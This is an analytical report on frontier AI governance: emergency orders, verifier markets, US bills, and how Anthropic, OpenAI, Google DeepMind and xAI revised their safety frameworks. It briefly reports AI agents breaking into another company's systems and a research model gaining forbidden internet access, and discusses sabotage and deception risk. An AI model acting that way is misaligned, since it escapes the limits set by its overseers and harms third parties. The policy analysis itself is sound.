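The objections are mostly about how officials used the power. The government had not published criteria for which models might lead to an order, or for what a developer would have to do to get one lifted. Without such criteria, other companies can't adjust their plans to avoid an order, and outsiders can't check whether the models were safe enough to return on 1 July. The administration's later testing framework was also secret. US export law exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules on court review, so a company that thinks an order is mistaken or vindictive has few ways to contest it.

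The same discretion lets officials do nothing when a model really is dangerous. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, accept that the executive branch can move very quickly but call it "capricious" and think it unwise to rely on it to prevent a catastrophe. Their argument is about this administration, but the same risk exists under any government that can act without stating a standard, because it violates no standard if it chooses not to act.

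### Can private verifiers keep up?

Gillian Hadfield, one of the governor's four advisers on California's November 2026 report, has long proposed that governments leave much of the updating to private regulators. Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these firms and follow its rules. The firms would compete for customers, giving them a reason to develop better and cheaper tests, and could change a test without waiting for a legislature.

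California legislators have tried parts of this. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. AB 1405, a more modest bill from the same year, would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct.

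Private regulators might also compete by being lenient, because AI companies would choose and pay them. Credit rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government checks the private regulators' results and withdraws the licences of those that fall short. This should work reasonably well for frequent harms, such as errors in medical software. It is a weaker safeguard against rare disasters, because a careless regulator may have a perfect record until the first disaster happens.

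There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment conducted with the state regulator in 473 factories. In one group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories in that group reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and measuring pollution is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe. But the results support the suggestion in California's report that the state could assign auditors to AI companies.

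The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national market for verifiers. Under the original July version, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Somewhat smaller companies would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own framework. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the auditor would need basic competence but not a licence.

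Developers would still choose their own verifiers. The bill guards against leniency by requiring verifiers to be licensed, banning misleading reports and having the Government Accountability Office study each year whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. That study could show Congress that the market was failing, but could not correct the failure.

ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that this market would take years to set up, while the July bill would have overridden state laws on the same subjects immediately and with no expiry date. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added that a court might strike down the bill's transparency duties but leave the ban on state rules in place. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* proposes that government do the verification itself at first, hand it over gradually if a healthy private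 market develops, and keep the authority to act. That would avoid the gap between overriding state laws and having a working market, provided the government can hire enough people to do the testing.

### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had published three detailed plans for regulating the most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. When Representative Lori Trahan revised FRONTIER in November, she removed a provision overriding such laws and added a category of risk from AI that improves itself.

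The MONITOR Act and FRONTIER would leave companies in different positions if officials did nothing. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a delay by the regulator would keep the model off the market. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, and a company could generally release a model unless the Commerce Secretary intervened. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government standards, and let the Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

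The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how much it matters whether a model can be released by default. It criticizes another proposed federal framework, which would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would then have very little effect. Under a licensing system, the same shortage of staff would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

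*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes SAFE as "built to adapt as the technology changes". SAFE's most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Officials could adjust these requirements without a new law. According to Hashim and colleagues, officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

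To enforce a limit on growth, officials need a reliable way to measure growth. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis, so a company close to its limit could argue for the method that showed the slowest growth. Officials could avoid part of this problem by limiting something easier to count, such as the computing power a company uses for research, which SAFE would also allow.

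SAFE would also be slow to start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin after 18 months. At the middle rate METR measured, the length of tasks leading models can complete would double about four times in that period. The sponsors published their discussion draft on 2 December, and unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so even the first vote probably won't happen soon.

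The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, including the minimum contents of a company's safety framework. The July version put a new under secretary in charge of almost everything, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill did not set up a proper office for the job. An earlier draft bill would have authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts. The short deadline will do little to speed up rulemaking if officials don't have the staff to meet it.

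The under secretary's power to update the rules was also limited because it only extended to raising, not lowering, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide which developers the law applies to. Raising them would free smaller developers from duties they no longer needed. But if a more efficient training method let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law would not cover it until Congress lowered the threshold.

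### What Amodei now proposes

Anthropic's position on legislation has changed as its models have improved. Amodei has written that for years safety advocates, including Anthropic, focused on measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and chip export controls. Few policymakers wanted more, and nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer.

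In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a law:

- duties to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- evaluators working inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. SAFE already includes close equivalents of most items on this list, so Anthropic's public position is now near the strictest of the three bills.

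Amodei's November essay is an early outline, and there is reason to wait for the details. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A principle such as "speed limits" could lead to a strict cap or to a number that no company expects to reach. The effect would depend more on who sets the limit and how easily they can change it than on the principle.

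### Acting first and hearing objections later

| Way to change a rule | Who decides | How fast | How a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EU law | Parliament and national governments | 8 months for the 2026 amendments | Lobbying, then the EU courts |
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Usually 3 to 6 months after the Commission adopts it | EU courts, if the act affects it directly |
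| EU code of practice | AI Office and independent experts | 9 months for the first version | Refuse to sign |
| SB 53 definitions | California's legislature | Usually the January after a bill passes | Lobbying, then the courts |
| China's interim measures | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | 4 months from draft to effect | Comments on the draft |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Immediately | Appeal to the department, with little court review |
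| Emergency order under FRONTIER (July version) | Commerce Secretary | Immediately, if the risk leaves no time for notice | Fast hearing, then the federal courts |

FRONTIER's emergency orders come closest to combining speed with a fair hearing. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary finding, but the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state what the company must do to end it. At the hearing, the burden of proof would be on the Secretary, not the company.

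Those rules address most of the objections to the June 2026 order. They would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose. This would conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, a July bill that would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

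The United States has used temporary orders of this kind against new drugs since the 1980s. When chemists sell a slightly altered version of a banned drug, the Drug Enforcement Administration can ban the new one after 30 days' notice. The ban lasts two years and can be extended by one year while officials gather the evidence for a permanent ban. In 2018 the agency temporarily banned a whole class of fentanyl-related substances instead of banning each version separately. Congress extended that ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025.

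The fentanyl case supports both sides of the argument about emergency powers. Officials reacted within weeks, and they banned a whole class of substances, so chemists could not escape the ban with a minor change. But the temporary ban lasted seven years, and critics complained throughout that it covered substances nobody had tested, some of which might have been harmless or medically useful. An AI order that the Secretary could renew every 90 days might also last for years. Requiring a court to examine fresh evidence at each renewal would make that less likely, if the judges were willing to question the government's experts.

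## How have AI companies revised their own safety frameworks?

A company can change its own safety framework without an outsider's consent, whereas even an emergency order has to come from someone else. Frameworks are therefore the quickest of all these rules to revise. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had replaced it eight times by July 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

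Quick revision is useful when a company has learned something, but it also lets a company escape a promise that is about to become burdensome. Outsiders can't see the motive for a new version, though they can see whether it is stricter, looser or only clearer, and whether it was published shortly before the old text would have applied.

### The original promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level described what a model could do and which safeguards it would need. The company had to have security against theft in place before it trained a model at a given level, and protection against misuse before it released the model. Anthropic placed the models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially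 increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could complete half of a set of tasks testing whether they could survive and copy themselves without human help.

Under its new policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models reached a level before its safeguards met that level's requirements. The default was therefore a halt, which the company could end only by finishing the safeguards. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about the policy, described the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature and stressed that the company was acting unilaterally.

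A footnote in the 2023 text ruled out using the risks of other companies' models as an excuse, because that could start a "race to the bottom". Williams and Freund describe one narrow exception, under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate.

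Anthropic's promise had conditions from the start, and they became looser in 2024. The opening of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gave little indication of this, still describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### Small amendments in 2024 and 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In 2024 one round of tests finished three days late. The second version extended the interval to six months, and Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests.

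The three-day delay was trivial, and the explanation is plausible. A full test of a model takes weeks, and a hurried one can miss abilities that a determined attacker would find. The company also kept a second trigger for testing, a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods. But the new interval allowed the evidence to get twice as old between tests.

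Anthropic admitted to three other shortfalls in the same review. It had changed its test of autonomy without changing the policy, some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and one set of evaluations did not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls had put no one at much risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. Few companies publish a list of their own broken requirements, but Anthropic then relaxed several of the requirements it had broken.

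The second version of Anthropic's framework was stricter in requiring the company to make a positive case that a model was far from a threshold, where passing a fixed set of tests had previously been enough. It also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. But the ability to survive and replicate no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically. It became a "checkpoint" that called for more testing, because Anthropic had decided that the original level of that ability did not justify ASL-3 safeguards.

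Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 31 March 2025, dropped a central promise of the first version, which was to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. The promise was meant to ensure that Anthropic always knew where the next limit was. Anthropic came to consider this needlessly complicated because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Seven weeks later, it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time.

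Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. It changed a footnote about which potential model thieves the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

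Anthropic gave two reasons for the new scope in the changelog: the main danger at ASL-3 was that large numbers of people would trick a released model into helping with weapons, which doesn't require stealing it, and few employees were capable of a theft anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that a company should not quietly weaken a requirement just before it has to meet it. Both could be right, since Anthropic was defending the scope and Greenblatt was criticizing the timing. Anthropic did not explain the timing there or state whether its security would have met the old wording.

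### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic completely rewrote its safety framework in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. It sorted its earlier commitments, and some new ones, into company plans, recommendations for the whole industry, and commitments that depend on competitors.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and the difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. At that point, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep central records of all its critical AI development and analyse them with AI, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results. The industry recommendation goes much further. Under it, every leading developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a powerful state could use or steal its models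 to cause a catastrophe. Meeting this standard would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from RAND, a US research institute, which means protection against theft by governments. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" the standard but has not committed to meeting it alone.

The competitor commitments cover three situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
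- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

If Anthropic is a month ahead of two rivals, one careful and one careless, neither of its commitments to delay applies, because it doesn't have a significant lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. This is also the situation that worries Anthropic most, and its stated reason for the rewrite. The policy still allows the company to pause whenever it wants, as version 3.1 made explicit, and in late November 2026 it delayed a model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But development now continues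 by default, unless Anthropic decides otherwise or one of two unusual situations arises, whereas under the first version it stopped unless the safeguards were ready.

Williams and Freund also found smaller losses, including that Anthropic had removed references to nuclear and radiological weapons and to cyber operations without explaining why. The company had never set a formal threshold for cyber operations and had only noted that it was assessing them. Leaving them out looks worse after a summer in which Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests. However, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

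Anthropic's old policy required an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. The case had to explain how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had already voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public lost little information, but the company no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

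### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite, the first being that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies end, which creates review lag within a single company.

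Anthropic also found the political climate hostile to regulation. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but this mostly didn't happen. Finally, some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had concluded that its highest security level was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

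The familiar argument about competition connects all of this, along with the point that a careful developer that stopped alone would lose the money and models it needs for safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up a promise because of a conflict it expected but had not yet faced. Doing so was more honest than waiting for the conflict and then breaking the promise, but it also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

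### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months on all its released models, and on internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

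A Risk Report must also cover any departure from the safeguards described in the last one, which gives the public a regular comparison between what the company said it would do and what it did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy itself since the previous report.

The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them goals and not hard commitments. In May 2026 Anthropic listed seven. By 19 October, Anthropic had recorded the following results:

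| Goal in May 2026 | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental security projects | September 2026, after a first deadline of 15 May | "Broadly achieved", with less physical security than planned |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 2026 | Achieved |
| Keeping Claude's training in line with its published principles | October 2026 | Retired, partly done |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards | January 2027 | Achieved early |
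| Automated investigation of misuse | January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of AI development | January 2027 | Open |
| General security improvements | July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The best-documented success is the automated attack system. Anthropic compared it with outsiders it had paid to find ways around its biological weapons filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the humans had taken weeks or months.

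The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to check its training data systematically against the principles it publishes for its Claude models. It ran the check on a sample, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It also tested its arguments about the models' behaviour less extensively than it had intended. That may be a sensible use of staff, but the company set the goal, judged the result and withdrew the goal 18 days after it was due. Because the goal was public, readers at least know that the company withdrew it.

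### Who approves a change, and who finds out

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, propose amendments to it. The board approves them after consulting the *Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and list what changed. It doesn't have to give advance notice or invite comments, so the public may first hear of a change when it is already in force. The officer is also an insider, and the role passed from one co-founder to another when the policy's second version came out, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

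Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to being an independent check. Anthropic set it up so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

The Trust gained several powers in 2026. Any Risk Report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks needs approval from both the board and the Trust. Since version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April, the Trust can also demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. But the trustees still have only a right to be consulted about the policy itself, so they cannot stop the board from rewriting it except by choosing different directors.

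Anthropic must obtain outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. They have 30 days to comment publicly, and may criticise the redactions. They cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there.

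Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, so its next heavily redacted report should need such a review. This is open to some argument, because the rule refers to a particular model, while the declaration was about the company's overall progress. Separately, a third party checks each year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

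The 2026 amendments also reduced employees' access to Risk Reports. Version 3.0 gave the full reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Version 3.4, of 8 July, guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to tell the public whenever it has removed something, which it was already doing.

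The definition of the research threshold changed twice in those months. In February it referred to AI compressing two years of past progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in the models' abilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. The change clarifies the definition, but it also excludes a situation in which AI is doing a great deal of the research. Anthropic nonetheless declared the threshold met four months later. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

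### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a "beta" in December 2023. The company would rate each model's risk from low to critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical.

The second version of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, kept only the high and critical risk levels. It still tracked biological, chemical and cyber risks and added AI that improves itself, but it dropped persuasion, which OpenAI preferred to handle through its usage rules. Nuclear and radiological risks and most kinds of autonomy became research topics, with no thresholds that required safeguards. OpenAI had rated several models as medium for persuasion and none as high, so the old rules were not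 about to block a release over persuasion. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI's summary of the changes did not mention that it had weakened its duty to test models that had received further training.

OpenAI also added a clause allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

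Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. In February 2025 the company removed the general threshold for autonomy, added recommended security levels, and set out an approach to models that might deceive their developers. It also warned that whether it followed the framework might depend on other developers adopting similar measures. A third version in September 2025 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, and extended safety reviews to some models that Google uses only internally.

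OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on persuasion, based on much the same evidence. Scientists have not agreed on how persuasive a model has to be before it becomes dangerous, so each company could defend its choice, whereas a regulator would have had to choose one answer for both.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made some commitments conditional on what their rivals do, so one careless developer could give the others grounds to relax theirs. Each might then cite the others as justification. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment makes such loosening less likely to go unnoticed, but does not prevent it.

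xAI had trouble finishing a framework at all. It published a draft in February 2025, for future models that it was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date, released its Grok 4 model in July and published the framework in August.

### Stricter, looser or clearer

| Change | Date | Direction | Shortly before the old text would have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
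| Anthropic: tests every six months instead of three | October 2024 | Looser | No, just after a missed deadline |
| Anthropic: no promise to define the next level in advance | March 2025 | Looser | Yes, by seven weeks |
| Anthropic: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | May 2025 | Looser | Yes, by eight days |
| Anthropic: promise to pause dropped | February 2026 | Looser | Perhaps, as one threshold was getting hard to rule out |
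| Anthropic: Risk Reports and Roadmap | February 2026 | Stricter | No |
| Anthropic: Trust gains powers over outside review | April 2026 | Stricter | No |
| Anthropic: research threshold redefined | April and July 2026 | Clearer, and slightly looser in July | Yes, by four months in July, but it was met anyway |
| OpenAI: persuasion dropped, competitor clause added | April 2025 | Looser | No |
| Google DeepMind: general autonomy threshold dropped, competitor clause added | February 2025 | Looser | Unclear |
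| Google DeepMind: manipulation threshold added | September 2025 | Stricter | No |

Companies may have made these changes late because people read a rule most carefully, and notice its faults, when they are about to have to follow it. Colorado's legislators and the EU's governments also rewrote their AI laws shortly before they were due to take effect. But if companies were only correcting mistakes, some of the late corrections should have made the next safeguard harder to meet. At Anthropic, the late changes to safeguards reduced what the company had to do next, while the stricter additions mostly concerned reporting or levels of AI ability that were further off. Three or four cases can't prove a motive, but they justify some suspicion.

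### Can a company bind itself?

This argument dates back to the first frameworks. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended them in a LessWrong post, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that it is easier to persuade a company to stop under stated conditions than to stop now. Siméon Campos replied the same month, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, that the commitments were too vague and could reassure governments that might otherwise regulate. After version 3.0, Campos looks closer to the truth about the pause. The record on regulation is more mixed, because the frameworks also became a model for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

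Critics now object that a promise is not a commitment if the company that made it can rewrite it. A company that amends its policy in time will never violate it, so outsiders learn very little from a perfect compliance record. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow it down and would stop if he believed that AI could not be built safely. His position is hard to reconcile with how most people read the 2023 policy.

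*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), also on LessWrong, gives the best defence. Karnofsky led the rewrite and had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023. One of the original aims was to create a "forcing function", a rule that makes a large organisation treat safeguards as urgent because a model can't go ahead without them. Such a rule can work even if the board is free to change it, because staff plan around the current text and changing it attracts criticism. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons requests.

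That defence is weaker for version 3.0, because a target with no consequences attached puts less pressure on the company than a threatened pause. Anthropic answers that missing a public goal would embarrass it. But the retired goal drew far less attention than an abandoned pause would have.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to support it, on balance. They thought it was better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly than to keep it and either fall behind or use the exception. They also point to a perverse incentive in the old policy. If declaring a threshold met would require months of work or a halt, a company has a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic's admission in November that it had met the research threshold fits this argument, because the admission no longer required it to stop, though it also matters less for that reason.

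They were less persuaded by some of the details. They thought Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level, without giving its competitors much of an advantage. Anthropic also sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. And if the real problem is that acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, they thought Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation than it was in early 2026.

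California's SB 53 already makes part of this enforceable. It allows fines when a large developer breaks its own published framework. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must follow the existing version until it does. Anthropic meets these legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so the fines probably don't cover that policy's more ambitious promises.

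A waiting period would address the complaint about timing. If changes that loosen a framework had taken effect only after 90 days, the May 2025 footnote would have come too late for the first ASL-3 model, and Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or admit that it didn't. Changes that make a rule stricter could still apply immediately. Someone would have to decide which changes loosen the rules, because companies would call most of them clarifications. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could decide, if it had the power to reject changes as well as discuss them.

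## Have company safety frameworks held back a model?

Anthropic loosened parts of its framework shortly before they would have applied, but the framework still affected some of its models. In the clearest example, from May 2025, the company applied stronger safeguards to one new model than to another it released the same day. Most interruptions since then had other causes. OpenAI paused training after incidents, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Anthropic later delayed a training run that its policy would apparently have let it start.

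### The safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used that level. The company could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established this. Its policy required it to treat an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold. In one trial, participants who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

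In its current policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen for weapons questions, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and extra security controls. These measures cost money. A prototype classifier that Anthropic described in January 2025 raised the computing power needed to run a model by about 24%, although later versions added much less.

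Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without ASL-3 protections, because that model had tested below the threshold. The company faced the same competitors and laws with both models, so the test results probably explain the difference. No regulator had required the extra safeguards, and no incident had prompted them. Anthropic might have filtered weapons questions anyway to avoid a scandal, but the framework gave it a reason to build the filters in advance and a rule for when to switch them on.

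There is no public evidence that the framework delayed Opus 4. The framework limited which questions the model would answer and probably made the model harder to steal. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology under its own framework. It added safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definite proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

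### Releases that companies delayed or limited

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did postpone an open-weight model that month, meaning one that anyone can download and modify, because the company wanted more safety tests and could not take the model back after release. Researchers then trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that even this copy did not reach the "high" level in its framework, and released the original model on 5 August.

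In this case, the framework set the standard the model had to meet, and a worse result might have stopped the release. But the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a strong open model on the day of Altman's announcement, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep working on its own model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to the framework and how much to competition.

In April 2026 Anthropic set its strictest voluntary limit on a release by offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic had to make the decision outside it. Anthropic stated in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that the policy had not required the limit.

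Two months later, the government was stricter than the company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, and the Commerce Department's export-control order followed three days later. The order, whatever its merits, kept off the market a model whose safeguards Anthropic had evidently judged good enough for public release under its own procedures.

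### OpenAI's pauses

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access.

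These are some of the few known cases of a leading developer interrupting training for safety reasons. OpenAI's framework mainly ties safeguards to what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon. The problem in July and September was that models had reached systems they were supposed to be kept away from. A model can do that without crossing a threshold for catastrophic harm, so a company could follow such a framework and have no reason under it to stop training.

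In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described the changes it had made. It no longer allows live internet access during training of its leading models, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has adopted *safety cases*, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

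The new reviews could give OpenAI a reason to hold back a model before anything goes wrong. For now, they are evidence that an incident can change a framework in ways that a year of ordinary revisions had not. OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to act, because its agents had broken into another company and it needed customers to trust it with their own systems.

### When does AI research count as automated?

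Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most direct test of its current framework. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the company's models start improving twice as fast, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration".

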